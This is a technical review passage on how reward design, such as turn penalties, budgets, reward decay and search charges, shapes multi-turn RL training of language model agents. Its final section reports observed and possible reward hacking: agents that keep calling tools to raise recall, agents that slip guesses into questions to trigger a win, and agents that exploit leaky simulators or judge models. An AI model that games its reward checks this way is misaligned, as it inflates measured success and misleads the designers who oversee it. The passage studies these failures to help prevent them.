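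Not all of this carries over to language models. The argument for Q-learning needs a table in which untried actions keep their original values, and GRPO has no such table. If every rollout in a group has the same charge, subtracting the group's mean removes it, and the model doesn't come to prefer questions it hasn't asked. Using a critic, as PPO does, comes closer to the Q-learning effect. Until the critic has learned to predict the charges, the actions the model takes will tend to look worse than expected, and training will make them less likely. Even with a critic, a conversation rarely returns to the same state, so the model can't rule out the options one by one.

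A language model also has less need of this kind of help, because its first questions are already far better than random. The finding about hitting the goal is the most relevant. Under GRPO with a reward of −1 per turn, every rollout that runs out of turns gets the same return, so the model needs some early successes before it can learn anything useful from the penalty. A warm-up can provide those successes. In Auzina and colleagues' version of Twenty Questions, the 1.7-billion-parameter model won no games before its warm-up and 10% afterwards, and the 4-billion-parameter model went from 5% to 13%.

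Vasan and colleagues' robots also could not quit early, since an episode ended when the robot reached the goal. Many language model agents can end an episode at any time.

### The charge in Delta-Belief-RL

The most direct evidence that a per-turn penalty helps language models learn comes from Auzina and colleagues' comparison of reward mixtures for Delta-Belief-RL. Of the terms they used to stabilise training, the penalty of 0.05 per turn (compared with a reward of 2 for a win) had the largest effect, although they had added it mainly to reduce the number of turns.

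The result is puzzling, because the charge ought to cancel when training compares same-numbered turns. On turn 5, every game still in progress pays 0.05, and subtracting the average leaves nothing. The charge could survive in at least two ways:

- Training might fill in a reward of zero for games that have already ended. A game still running on turn 15 would then score −0.05 against 0, so its late turns would count as worse.
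- Training might add up the charge over the whole game and apply the total to every turn, as it does with the reward for winning. A win on turn 8 would then score 1.60 on each turn, and a win on turn 15 would score 1.25.

The appendix labels the penalty "traj", presumably for trajectory, which fits the second reading. But the text describes a constant penalty on each turn, and the published formula doesn't show which reading is correct. Under either reading, the penalty cancels out when every game in a group runs to the turn limit, so it can't have helped much with words the model never found. Its benefit probably came from groups with at least one win.

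A per-turn penalty is also unusually safe in this version of Twenty Questions because the agent can't quit. Each turn deducts 0.025 of the reward for success, so a full game of 20 turns deducts half of it. If the agent could quit on the first turn, one that usually played to the cap would have to win nearly 48% of its games to justify playing. The trained models won about 25% and 34%, so, ignoring the belief rewards, both would almost certainly have earned more by quitting at once. The same penalty might have produced a very different result in a customer-service or research agent that can end the episode.

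The charge for turns doesn't fully explain the drop in turns. The GRPO baseline had the same charge, but its number of questions per game fell more slowly.

### Charging for a habit

Some designers charge only for a particular behaviour, so the agent can avoid the charge by acting differently instead of ending the episode. *HiPER* (2026) describes an agent that sets itself a subgoal, such as finding and cooling a cup, and decides at each step whether to keep it or switch to another. Keeping it incurs a small charge. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the household simulation ALFWorld, success was 76.6% without the charge and 95.3% with a charge of 0.3. Every charge tested between 0.1 and 0.5 gave more than 90%, so the exact size of the charge mattered much less than whether there was one.

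*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a penalty for violations, which are apparently commands that the environment doesn't accept. The experiment used PPO to train two agents from the same model for 100 steps, one with the penalty and one without. After the first violation in an episode, the unpenalised agent made about ten more and the penalised agent about five more. The penalised agent also explored more widely during training, and its lead in success appeared only after the first 50 steps. This order is consistent with better exploration leading to the higher success rate, but a single pair of training runs can't establish that.

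Neither experiment shows that a flat charge per turn would work as well. In Twenty Questions, the closest equivalent is the penalty for repeating a question, which the agent can avoid by asking a new one. A flat charge penalises a good new question as much as a repeated one. It could improve the questions only indirectly, because better questions lead to earlier wins and so fewer charges.

### Tight caps during training

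Developers can also save turns by lowering the cap, but this can prevent learning. Kalyan and Andrews trained a second copy of their legal search model that had to answer after at most two turns. The share of its answers that cited the correct document stayed between 10% and 15%, while the unrestricted model's share rose from about 40% to 85% over 300 training steps.

Kalyan and Andrews blame a shortage of successes, which left GRPO too few good rollouts to learn from. This is probably only part of the explanation. If every question were equally hard, a success rate of 10% to 15% would still give 47% to 62% of their six-rollout groups at least one success. Their reward also gave partial credit for finding the right document, which can give failed rollouts different rewards.

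The questions were probably not equally hard. Two turns allow one search and one look at a document, so the model cannot search again if the first search fails. Its successes may have come mostly from a few easy questions that it could already answer, with the rest too hard to answer in two turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, answered 33% of the questions correctly from a single round of retrieval, which suggests that the smaller model could have improved somewhat under the cap. The reward may also have held it back, because "I don't know" scored higher than any wrong answer and gave a model that seldom found the document a safe alternative to trying.

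A horizon curriculum might avoid this problem by starting with a short cap on turns and raising it as the model improves. Early episodes would take little compute to generate, and the credit for each result would be spread over fewer turns. But the first cap has to be long enough for the model to succeed reasonably often. With groups of six and equally hard questions, a success rate of about 32% would leave only one group in ten without a success. By that standard, a two-turn cap was too short to start with for the legal search model, even if Kalyan and Andrews had raised it later.

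### Negative credit without a charge

Training can discourage tool calls even when the reward has no term for them. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) traces this to the way a common multi-turn version of GRPO averages rewards. Each rollout earns a terminal reward of 1 or 0, and training counts it once per turn when calculating the group's mean and standard deviation. The advantages then sum to zero over all turns, but not necessarily over the turns that call a tool.

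Suppose three rollouts each make one tool call and then answer correctly. A fourth makes three calls and then answers wrongly. Six of the ten turns belong to successful rollouts, so the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Every turn in a success gets +0.82, and every turn in the failure gets −1.22. There are three tool calls on each side, so the calls get

3 × 0.82 − 3 × 1.22 ≈ −1.2

and the four final answers together get about +1.2. Training pushes against calling tools and towards answering, even though every rollout used a tool and three out of four succeeded. In general, the total credit for tool calls is negative whenever failed rollouts contain more tool-call text per turn than successful ones.

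Giving long rollouts more weight can make this worse. Many training programs average over all the text in a batch, so a rollout that is twice as long has twice the influence. If all turns in the example have the same length, the tool calls contribute −0.12 to this average, compared with +0.08 if each rollout had equal weight. In the paper's measurements, weighting by length turned positive credit for tool calls into negative credit in 73.6% of batches.

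Retries add to the imbalance. When a tool call fails, the model tends to try again, which adds more calls to the rollout. If the final answer is wrong, every call gets a negative advantage, including a retry that worked. Incorrect rollouts had higher retry rates than correct ones in all four models the paper examined on a set of maths problems.

The paper links these effects to a decline during training. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learning to solve maths problems by running code improved at first, then fell below a version trained without tools. Its tool calls failed more often, but it still used tools about as much, so negative credit doesn't always make calls rarer. In a separate comparison, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with another method, ReTool, increasingly answered without tools.

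The proposed remedy has three parts. When the tool calls for a problem have a negative average advantage, training raises all their advantages equally to bring the average to zero. Training also compares the success of rollouts with and without tools on the same problem and favours the more successful choice. The third part trains the model to imitate tool calls from earlier correct rollouts. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 28.6% to 33.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.9% to 43.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model. In the simulated shop WebShop, the smaller model's success rate rose from 56.8% to 67.2%.

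The first part is the best test of the explanation because it only cancels negative credit. Removing it lowered the smaller model's score on the maths benchmarks by 3.0 percentage points. Removing the imitation lowered the score just as much, so the gain from the whole package overstates how much harm the negative credit did.

The imbalance between kinds of turn can arise in a research or support agent that chooses between gathering more information and answering, particularly if hard cases lead to both more searches and more failures. Such an agent may already lose credit for searching, and a penalty per turn would discourage searching further. The imbalance can't arise in Twenty Questions because every turn is a question or a guess.

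## How can the price of a turn be set?

It is hard to choose a step penalty that makes an agent ask roughly one question per task, because the number of questions also depends on how hard the tasks are and how good the model's questions are. In some tasks, such as the eight-candidate game, no penalty makes a single question the best choice. Designers therefore usually work by trial and error. They train a model, count its questions, change the penalty and train again. If they want a different number of questions, they have to start over.

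The right penalty can also change during training. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. The share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. With a fixed penalty for searching, accuracy stayed below that of a model rewarded only for its answers, and training collapsed around step 250 as searches fell sharply. A smaller penalty might have avoided the collapse, but the designer could not know that before training.

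Researchers have tried three alternatives: adjusting the price during training until the agent meets a budget, reducing the reward only when the agent succeeds, and varying the price from task to task.

### Setting a budget instead of a price

Under a budget, the designer chooses d, the average number of questions that the agent may ask per episode. The problem becomes:

maximise average success, subject to (average number of questions) ≤ d

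This is a constrained Markov decision process. The standard method replaces the limit with a price λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and maximises

average success − λ × (average number of questions − d)

For any fixed λ, the part λ × d is a constant, so the agent faces an ordinary penalty of λ per question. The difference is that the training program changes λ after every batch of episodes:

λ ← λ + η × (average number of questions in the batch − d)

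The price never goes below zero, and η controls how fast it moves. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, set η to 0.1. With a budget of 0.75, the price then rises by 0.02 after a batch that averages 0.95 questions and falls by 0.02 after one that averages 0.55. The price settles when the average matches the budget, or at zero if the agent stays within the budget without a price.

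Because the budget is an average across tasks, the agent can ask three questions about one task and none about the next. If a question has the same price λ in every task, the best policy is to ask whenever a question adds more than λ to the chance of success. This is also the best way to divide a limited number of questions among tasks.

An average budget can be hard to meet by setting a price when the tasks are all alike. Suppose the budget in the eight-candidate game is 1.5 questions. The best policy asks all three questions in half of the games and guesses immediately in the other half, which wins 56% of the time. No price makes this policy better than every other. The agent should always ask if the price is just below the break-even point of about 0.29 and never ask if it is just above. At the break-even price, every mixture of the two is equally good, so the price would keep crossing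 that point. This is less of a problem with varied tasks, because a small rise in the price removes only the questions that help least.

### A coding model under a budget

Rajput and Vogelstein used this method to train a coding model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The benchmark, HumanEvalComm, consists of short programming problems with descriptions that are deliberately ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. On each turn, the model either asks for clarification or submits code, which ends the episode. GPT-4o-mini has the full description and plays the user. The score is the share of hidden tests that the code passes. The penalty applies to each question rather than each turn, so the model can't reduce it by asking several questions in one turn.

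They trained ten models at seven budgets, with two runs each at 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, and tested them on 417 problems.

| Version | Questions per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.856 | 0.690 |
| Budget 0.5, two runs | about 0.45 | 0.683 and 0.719 |
| Budget 0.75, first run | 0.782 | 0.761 |
| Budget 0.75, second run | 0.719 | 0.748 |
| Budget 1.0, first run | 0.859 | 0.778 |
| Budget 1.0, second run | 1.072 | 0.764 |

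With a budget of 0.75, both runs scored higher than the untrained model (by 7.1 and 5.8 percentage points) and asked fewer questions. A budget of 0.5 roughly halved the number of questions without significantly changing the score. Budgets of 0 and 0.25 lowered the score below the untrained model's, and budgets above 1.0 brought no further gain.

The budget doesn't account for the whole improvement. At budgets of 1.5 and 2.0, the price stayed at about zero throughout training, and those models also beat the untrained one. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore produced much of the gain, and some of it came from better code. In one example, the task describes a function for the area of a triangle and mentions a side and a "high". The untrained model asks whether "high" means the height, learns that it does, and then scores zero because it submits a bare formula instead of a function. A trained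 model submits the same formula inside a proper function without asking anything.

The questions sometimes improved too. When another description broke off mid-sentence, the untrained model asked what to do with an empty list, while a trained model asked what the task was. Rajput and Vogelstein acknowledge they can't separate the two effects.

Comparing budgets gives a better idea of the price's effect. Lowering the budget from 1.0 to 0.75 cut about 0.2 questions per problem and lowered the score by about 1.7 points, averaged over two runs at each budget. But the two runs at a budget of 0.5 differ by 3.6 points, so this estimate is rough. The training set was also small, with 303 problem descriptions based on 64 original problems, and all the results come from one benchmark.

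Rajput and Vogelstein didn't train a model with a fixed penalty, so it isn't clear whether an adjustable penalty beats a well-chosen fixed one. Their method removes the need to search for a penalty, but a designer who doesn't know the right budget still has to try several, and each run took about 11 hours on two GPUs.

The final value of λ also can't be used directly as a fixed penalty elsewhere, because the training program rescales the advantages for success and for questions to the same spread before combining them. A λ of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean that the penalty for a question is 0.3 times the reward for a success.

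The model starts each turn with a marker that commits it to asking or answering, and training leaves this marker out of the update. The price therefore makes the wording of questions less likely, but affects the decision to ask only indirectly, through the weights they share. This may also explain why the tightest budgets failed. With a budget of 0, the model was still asking questions after all 80 rounds of training.

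### Making late successes worth less

A designer can avoid choosing a budget by reducing the reward for a success as the number of turns grows, while leaving failures at zero. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that receives vague requests about maths, programming and document editing. If the final answer is right after n clarifying turns, the reward is

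S + S × E × H, with E = (N − n) / (N − 1)

S is the basic reward for a right answer, and N is the maximum number of turns, five. H is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how helpful the questions were. A wrong answer receives no reward.

The second part of the reward applies only if the agent asked a question. A right answer therefore earns up to 2S after one question, up to 1.5S after three, and only S after five or none. The first question raises the maximum reward, and later ones reduce it.

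This may encourage unnecessary questions when requests are clear, although Chen, Jiang and colleagues intended the reward to favour direct answers in those cases. On a separate test, their model asked for clarification on 49% of ambiguous questions but also on 29% of clear ones. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, did so on 15% of ambiguous questions and 4% of clear ones. The warm-up on examples with clarifying questions could also be responsible.

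They tested the parts of the reward separately on the maths task:

| Reward for a right answer | Accuracy | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 32.7% | 1.80 |
| Basic reward only | 27.5% | 2.04 |
| Efficiency without helpfulness | 25.1% | fewest |
| Helpfulness without efficiency | not stated as a figure | 2.63 |

Rewarding efficiency alone did slightly worse than ignoring it, because the model answered before it had the information it needed. Rewarding efficiency helped only when combined with a reward for helpful questions. This result is hard to apply elsewhere because scoring helpfulness requires a second model to judge every conversation.

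In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a 3-billion-parameter model gets up to five attempts at a maths problem and is told only to try again after a wrong answer. A success on turn t earns a reward of γ^t. Liu and colleagues compared γ = 0.5 with a reward that falls by 0.2 per turn and with a constant reward. Success rates were similar, but the model with γ = 0.5 took about 10% fewer actions.

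A γ of 0.5 is a very steep discount for an agent that gathers information, since one more question would have to double the chance of success to be worthwhile. It did no visible harm here because every turn is an attempt at the answer, and the model can't improve its chances by asking a question first. The experiment therefore gives little guidance on choosing γ for Twenty Questions or customer support.

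The choice of what to count matters as well. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *WebSeer*, trained a 14-billion-parameter agent that searches the web, reads pages and can submit several answers during training. After each submission it sees a score for how well the answer matches the right one. The reward for the answer is

r × α^T

where r is the score, T is the number of submissions and α is at most 1. Searches don't affect T, so the agent can search as often as it likes before its first answer. This suits the final test, which allows only one submission.

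The number of searches fell anyway. After the warm-up, the most common number of tool calls on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, was about 10, with up to 50 in some episodes. After reinforcement learning, most episodes had between 5 and 8. He and colleagues describe this as the model learning, without a fixed rule, to search enough but not too much. However, their reward also subtracts up to 1 for very long output, which may have discouraged long searches.

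Allowing only one submission during training lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 67.3% on HotpotQA and from 78.9% to 76.0% on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. This comparison shows the value of letting the model try again, but it can't isolate the effect of the discount because it removes the extra submissions.

### Charging for searches the agent didn't need

Tang and colleagues responded to the collapse under a fixed penalty by making the charge depend on the question. SAAS works out the charge as follows:

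1. The model answers each training question eight times, four times without access to search and four times with it.
2. If at least two of the four attempts without search are right, the model probably knows the answer, and each search costs 0.05.
3. If no attempt without search is right but at least one with search is, the question needs searching. The program finds the right answer that took the fewest searches and charges 0.05 for each search beyond that number.
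4. In all other cases, searches are free.

The deduction applies only to completely correct answers, which otherwise earn 1. Tang and colleagues introduce it only after the first stage of training, once accuracy stops improving. The current model generates the eight attempts, so a question's classification changes as the model learns.

SAAS uses GRPO's magnification of small reward differences. Suppose all four attempts with search available are right and use 0, 1, 1 and 2 searches on a question that needs none. The rewards are 1, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90, and GRPO turns them into advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The pressure to stop searching is therefore strongest when the model reliably gets the answer right. If the group includes a wrong answer, the advantages again depend mainly on whether each attempt succeeded.

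Tang and colleagues compared SAAS with GRPO rewarded only for its answers, on seven sets of factual questions.

| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, SAAS | Searches, GRPO | Searches, SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 46.5% | 45.8% | 2.26 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 50.2% | 48.7% | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 53.6% | 52.8% | 2.21 | 1.25 |

On average, SAAS cut searches by 43% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell more on questions that combine several facts, such as those in HotpotQA. There, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.6% as its searches dropped from 3.02 to 0.96 per question, so some of the searches it stopped making must have been useful. On TriviaQA, where most questions ask for a single fact, its accuracy stayed at about 74% while searches fell from 2.26 to 0.56 per question.

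When Tang and colleagues applied the penalty from the start, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 40.9%, compared with 45.8% for the full method, and it searched less (0.95 times per question). Classifying the questions once, before training, gave 42.8%. Both versions still applied the penalty selectively, but that isn't enough if it starts too early or relies on outdated information about what the model knows.

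Four attempts are also a small sample. If the model can answer a question correctly without searching 30% of the time, there is a 35% chance that at least two of four attempts are right and SAAS treats searching as unnecessary. For questions that need searching, a single lucky answer can set the standard for all the other attempts. This would be a serious problem in Twenty Questions, where one lucky guess on turn 4 would make every later win look wasteful.

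Because the penalty for unnecessary searches applies only to completely correct answers, a slightly worse answer can earn a higher reward. An exactly right answer with five unnecessary searches earns 0.75. If the right answer has two words and the model adds a third, the answer's word-overlap score is 0.8, and the same five searches don't reduce it.

### Choosing a method

If the designer knows how bad an extra turn is compared with a failure, they can set a fixed penalty per turn to match. An ideal policy would search only when the expected gain exceeded this penalty, so the penalty would not need to vary by question. SAAS varies it because models in training are not ideal, and a uniform penalty can make them stop searching before they have learned when searching helps.

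A budget makes more sense when the number of questions is limited but their price is unknown. For example, a company might only have enough experts to answer one question per support ticket. Decay requires neither a price nor a budget, but the designer must choose how fast the reward falls and can't predict how many turns the trained agent will use. SAAS needs answers that a program can check and a way to attempt the task without the tool. It also uses half its rollouts for attempts without search. Requests that the agent can't understand without asking the user would rarely qualify for the full charge, so SAAS helps less with them.

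The methods differ most when success is rare. In the constrained method, the price rises whenever the agent exceeds the budget, even if it has never succeeded. In Twenty Questions with a budget of 12 turns, a model that always used all 20 would raise Rajput and Vogelstein's price by 0.8 after every batch. The price would reach their maximum of 10 after 13 batches, possibly before the first win. An agent that could quit would then have a strong reason to. Starting with a loose budget and tightening it later might prevent this. The benefit of delaying the charge in SAAS also suggests this, but Rajput and Vogelstein kept each budget fixed.

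Reducing the reward only for successes avoids this danger, and so does SAAS. But neither approach teaches the agent to stop early on a hopeless task, so a customer whose problem the agent can't solve would have to answer questions until the turn cap.

None of these methods guarantees a limit after training. Rajput and Vogelstein's model trained with a budget of 0.25 questions per problem met it on 52 validation problems but averaged 0.417 in the final test, and one of the two models with a budget of 1.0 averaged 1.072. The program adjusts the price using the training problems, where the model picks its actions partly at random. In the test, the model faces new problems and always takes the option it rates highest, so the average can change even if training met the budget exactly. A designer who needs a firm limit still has to cap the number of turns.

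## When do agents earn reward without reaching the goal?

Every part of a reward except a fixed per-turn penalty depends on a measurement, which an agent can sometimes raise without getting closer to the goal. Researchers call this reward hacking. It requires only that pointless actions appear in high-scoring rollouts, not that the agent intends to cheat. Some of these failures happened in real training runs. Others are possible failures that designers guarded against in advance or that follow from the published rules.

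### Extra calls that cost nothing

The clearest observed case is in *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), in which Dariani, Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer chemistry questions with software tools. To find a compound's molecular weight, for example, the agent might look up the compound's number in a database and then pass that number to a second tool. Each training question comes with a list of the correct tool calls, 3.15 on average.

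One version of the reward was recall, the share of the required calls that the agent made:

recall = required calls made / required calls

Extra calls don't lower recall, the share of required calls that the agent made. The reward also ignored the final answer, so the agent gained nothing by finishing, while one more call might match a required one. The best policy was therefore to keep calling tools until the episode ended, and the agent learned to do almost that. The other three versions of the reward included precision, the share of the agent's calls that were required.

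| Reward | Calls per question | Calls to a tool already used | Episodes with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 18.33 | 49.6% | 97% |
| Recall and precision, tool names only | 3.13 | 0.6% | 0% |
| Recall and precision, names and inputs | 3.06 | 1.1% | 0% |
| Recall and precision, plus a score for the answer | 3.16 | 3.9% | 0% |

(Dariani and colleagues give the limit as 16 calls, so an average of 18.33 is puzzling. Some turns may have contained more than one call.)

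The problem was easy to notice, because almost no episode produced an answer. To fix it, Dariani and colleagues combined precision and recall in a standard measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a question needs three calls. An agent that makes those three and stops has an F1 of 1. If it makes 15 other calls as well, its recall is still 1, but its precision falls to 3/18 and its F1 to 0.29.

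F1 in effect penalizes each call, but the designer doesn't have to set the penalty. Another call raises the expected F1 only if its chance of being a required one is more than half the current F1. An agent that has made two of the three required calls and no others has an F1 of 0.8, so it should make another call only if that call is more than 40% likely to be right. An agent that has found nothing yet has an F1 of 0 and should try any call that has a chance of being right.

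The version of the reward that compares only tool names also has a loophole. It ignores repeats, so calling a required tool five times scores the same as calling it once. The agent rarely repeated calls this way. Repeating a tool never raised this reward, whereas extra calls sometimes raised recall. Training mainly reinforces an unpenalized action if it sometimes raises the reward, so a loophole doesn't always lead to bad behaviour.

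The two versions that score only tool calls ignore the answer, so an agent can still earn reward when its answer is wrong. After a warm-up on example solutions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 69.5% of the test questions correctly. Reinforcement learning then raised its F1 for choosing tools from 94.8% to 95.9%, but its share of correct answers fell to 64%. Two Qwen models trained the same way improved by 3 and 2.5 points. The test had only 200 questions, so the Llama model's drop could be due to chance.

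### Several questions in one turn

A per-turn penalty gives an agent a reason to combine questions. If the penalty is 0.05, asking two questions separately reduces the reward by 0.10, while asking "What is X, and what is Y?" reduces it by 0.05. A cap on turns has the same weakness, since an agent that asks three questions per turn can ask 60 in 20 turns.

Rajput and Vogelstein count each distinct question against the agent for this reason. Their user simulator includes a question count in every reply, and a message that asks for two pieces of information counts as two questions. They did this as a precaution, not in response to something their agent had done.

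Their trained agents sometimes combine questions. In one published example, a programming task omits the sort order for a list, and its rule about duplicates breaks off mid-sentence. The untrained model asks only about the sort order, and its code passes 85% of the tests. A trained model asks about both in one message, is penalized for two questions, and passes every test. Combining the questions helped here because the user was interrupted once instead of twice.

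Whether to penalize turns or questions depends on what bothers the user. If the user dislikes being interrupted, a penalty per turn is appropriate, and an agent that combines its questions is doing what the designer wants. If the user dislikes the effort of answering, a penalty per question is better. Auzina and colleagues tested their agents on a customer-service task and allowed only one question per message, because several at once can overwhelm a customer. In Twenty Questions, their simulator treats a message with several questions as invalid and gives a penalty of 5.

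Counting questions also leaves two possible loopholes, though neither has been reported as a failure. Under Rajput and Vogelstein's rules, a request to describe the full behaviour of a single concept counts as one question. An agent allowed few questions could therefore ask the user to explain everything, although a real user might find that harder than answering three narrow questions. A language model does the counting, so an agent might also learn wordings that the model undercounts.

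### Open questions and long replies

An information reward risks teaching an agent to ask broad questions such as "Can you tell me more about your situation?" These draw long replies, which are likely to affect what the agent does next. InfoPO rewards the agent when a reply makes its next action more probable than a placeholder would, whether or not the change is useful.

Kong and colleagues looked for this problem by comparing generic open questions with targeted ones, which ask about a specific detail that the task needs. Among the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 58.8% were targeted questions and 12.4% were generic ones. These shares don't prove that targeted questions score better, because the agent may have asked more of them. But targeted questions also scored higher when replies of similar length were compared. The correlation between length and reward was only 0.157,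 so length accounts for about 2.5% of the variation in reward.

In a second check, on TAU2-Bench, Kong and colleagues labelled each action as good, meaningless or an informative failure, and measured how much the reply to it affected the agent's next action. The average effect was 0.380 after good actions and 0.017 after meaningless ones, so meaningless actions earned almost no reward.

The feared behaviour appeared when the weight of the information reward stayed fixed instead of falling. Generic questions became much more common, and both conversations and messages got longer. In the full version, the number of turns rose early in training on two of the three benchmarks, but messages got steadily shorter. On the third, TAU2-Bench, the number of turns and the length of messages both fell from the start.

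The check doesn't cover another possible exploit, in which an agent earns the reward by repeating the user's words. If the user says "Friday" and the agent's next message begins "So you'd like Friday", the agent's words are much more probable with the user's reply than without it, even if the agent then ignores the date. This example is inferred from the formula, not observed.

### Guesses hidden inside questions

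An agent can also exploit the test for success. In Auzina and colleagues' version of Twenty Questions, the simulator ends the game with a win if a question mentions the secret word, even as one of several examples. They report that their agent learned to add examples to its questions about categories, for instance by asking whether the word is a vegetable like a carrot, onion or potato. The agent wins immediately if one of the examples is the secret word, and otherwise it still learns whether the category is right.

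In one published game, the secret word was "honeycrisp". On turn 19, the 4-billion-parameter model asked whether the fruit was a honeycrisp, a McIntosh or a cider apple, and won. A person playing by the usual rules would have answered yes, leaving the model one turn to choose among the three. The model had also wasted several questions by asking about bananas, grapes, peaches and pineapples after learning on turn 10 that the fruit was an apple, a pear or an orange.

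For a perfect player, the advantage is modest. Suppose each question can name three candidates and still split the rest in half. The number of candidates that t turns can always cover is then

N(t) = 3 + 2 × N(t − 1), with N(0) = 0

For 20 turns, this gives about 3.1 million, six times the limit of 524,288 under the usual rules. With 2,000 words, a perfect player would need at most ten turns instead of twelve. A weak player may gain more. If it reaches the last turn with nine equally likely words left, naming three of them gives it a one-in-three chance instead of one in nine.

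The win rates of 25% and 34% for Delta-Belief-RL include wins of this kind, and it's unclear how many. The comparison with standard GRPO is probably fair, since that model trained under the same rule. The comparison with DeepSeek-V3.2 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model is less fair, because the questioner isn't told that any mention of the word counts as a win. The small models could learn this over many training games, but the large ones had no training on the task.

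Auzina and colleagues kept the rule during training but used stricter checks in another test, Guess My City, which requires the agent to name the right city explicitly, ask one question at a time and propose only one city at a time. The agent's habit of listing examples still carried over. In a published game, it first asks whether the city is a major international one "like New York, London, or Paris".

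### Simulators that reveal too much

A user simulator usually has the answer, so an agent might learn to extract it from the simulator instead of working it out. The published prompts contain instructions to prevent this. Rajput and Vogelstein tell their simulator to answer only what the agent asks, keep replies brief and never reveal the tests or the full solution. The simulator for Guess My City must not name the city or its country.

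These are instructions to a language model, and they don't rule out strong hints. The Guess My City simulator also has to add information after each wrong guess. In a game about the Indian city of Ujjain, the agent wrongly suggested the state of Karnataka, and the simulator replied with a clue about the Mahakaleshwar temple, which is in Ujjain. The agent named the city on its next turn. An agent trained on this simulator could learn to make wrong guesses just to collect clues.

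A hint helps only if the agent can use it. On turn 7 of another game about Ujjain, the agent trained with standard GRPO received a hint from the simulator that the city was in central India near the Kshipra river. This nearly identifies the city, but the agent kept going through a list of Indian states and needed nine more turns.

The simulator may also decide whether the agent has won. In a murder mystery that Auzina and colleagues used as a test, a wrong accusation doesn't end the game. There are at most five suspects and 20 turns, so an agent could accuse every suspect. In one published game, the agent said the housekeeper was the most likely murderer. The simulator repeated the accusation almost word for word and continued the game. The agent then made much the same accusation and won.

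Auzina and colleagues used both games only for testing, so the results show weaknesses that training could exploit, but not an agent learning to exploit a simulator. Listing examples in Twenty Questions is stronger evidence of such learning, because the agent learned to do it during training. The Twenty Questions simulator can reply only "Yes", "No", "Invalid", "Repeated" or "Finished", so it can't give clues in its own words. A fixed set of replies is a more reliable safeguard than an instruction to keep a secret, but it isn't practical for customer service or most other conversations.

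### Rewards from a judge model

Some designers have a language model rate the agent's work, which gives the agent another way to earn reward without helping. The agent might learn to ask polite, detailed questions that earn high ratings even when it doesn't need the answers. *Reasoning While Asking* limits this by counting the helpfulness rating only if the final answer is right, although a needless question can still raise the reward for a right answer.

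A judge can also determine whether an agent succeeded. *SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained search agents without any human-written questions. A single model writes questions from a large document collection and then tries to answer them. The verifier, a frozen copy of the original model, compares each answer with the one the model supplied when it wrote the question.

The writer should produce questions that take several searches to answer. Earlier systems rewarded questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time, but a question about an obscure fact from a single document can also earn that reward. Tan and colleagues also found that the model sometimes read several documents and then wrote a question that could be answered from just one, even when it was told to write one that required more.

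They now require the writer to build an explicit chain of facts across documents. The verifier rejects questions that it can answer without searching or whose answers lack support. If some but not all attempts at a question succeed, the writer's reward before any penalties is

0.2 + 0.8 × min(h / 10, 1)

Here h is the smallest number of different searches in any successful attempt. Suppose one of eight attempts fails, six succeed with ten different searches each, and one succeeds with two. The reward is 0.36 instead of 1 because the two-search attempt shows that the question has a shortcut.

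The same model writes the reference answer and tries to match it, and the verifier started out identical to that model. If the model makes the same mistake in both roles and the verifier shares it, a wrong answer could earn full reward. Checking the reference answer against the documents reduces this risk but can't remove it, because the verifier does that checking too.

### Does rewarding only success avoid this?

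Zhao and colleagues argued that a terminal reward leaves an agent less to exploit. This is true of the chemistry agent, which would have earned nothing for making 18 tool calls without giving an answer. But a terminal reward still reinforces wasteful actions in successful episodes.

Tan and colleagues saw this happen with their agent, which can search for documents, open them and look for exact phrases inside them. Early in training, opening documents often helped the agent find the right answer, so the reward for correct answers reinforced opening them. Later it opened documents far too often, many of which it had already seen. Its episodes got longer, but it didn't find much new evidence.

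They added a penalty based on the ratio of documents opened to searches made:

penalty = 0.5 × (documents opened / searches − 1.5), kept between 0 and 0.5

An agent that makes 10 searches and opens 20 documents loses 0.25. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so a correct answer with the maximum penalty still scores higher than any wrong one.

Tan and colleagues chose a ratio so that the agent could still read many documents when a question required it. But the ratio doesn't distinguish new documents from reopened ones. An agent that makes one search and opens three of the results loses the full 0.5, even if all three are new. An agent that opens 20 documents after 8 searches also loses 0.5, but it could avoid the penalty by adding six pointless searches. Penalizing each reopened document would target the problem more directly. The full method raised a 9-billion-parameter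 model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 38.2% to 51.5%, but that gain includes the effect of the new way of writing questions, so it doesn't show how much the penalty helped.

A terminal reward also makes the success check more important, because nothing else in the reward can compensate for its errors. A strict check isn't always better. Dariani and colleagues tested a reward that checked whether the answer contained the exact values returned by the correct tool calls. Only 57% of the numerical values matched exactly, although 92% were within 1%. The check therefore marked many good answers as wrong, and training with it was the least stable of the versions that included precision.

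Errors in the success check can also be harder to notice than errors in an intermediate reward. When the chemistry agent exploited recall, the designers could see that it had stopped answering questions. An agent that exploits the success check raises the measured success rate, so it appears to be improving. A designer can catch this by testing the agent with a different, stricter check than the one used in training, or by reading some of the games it won.

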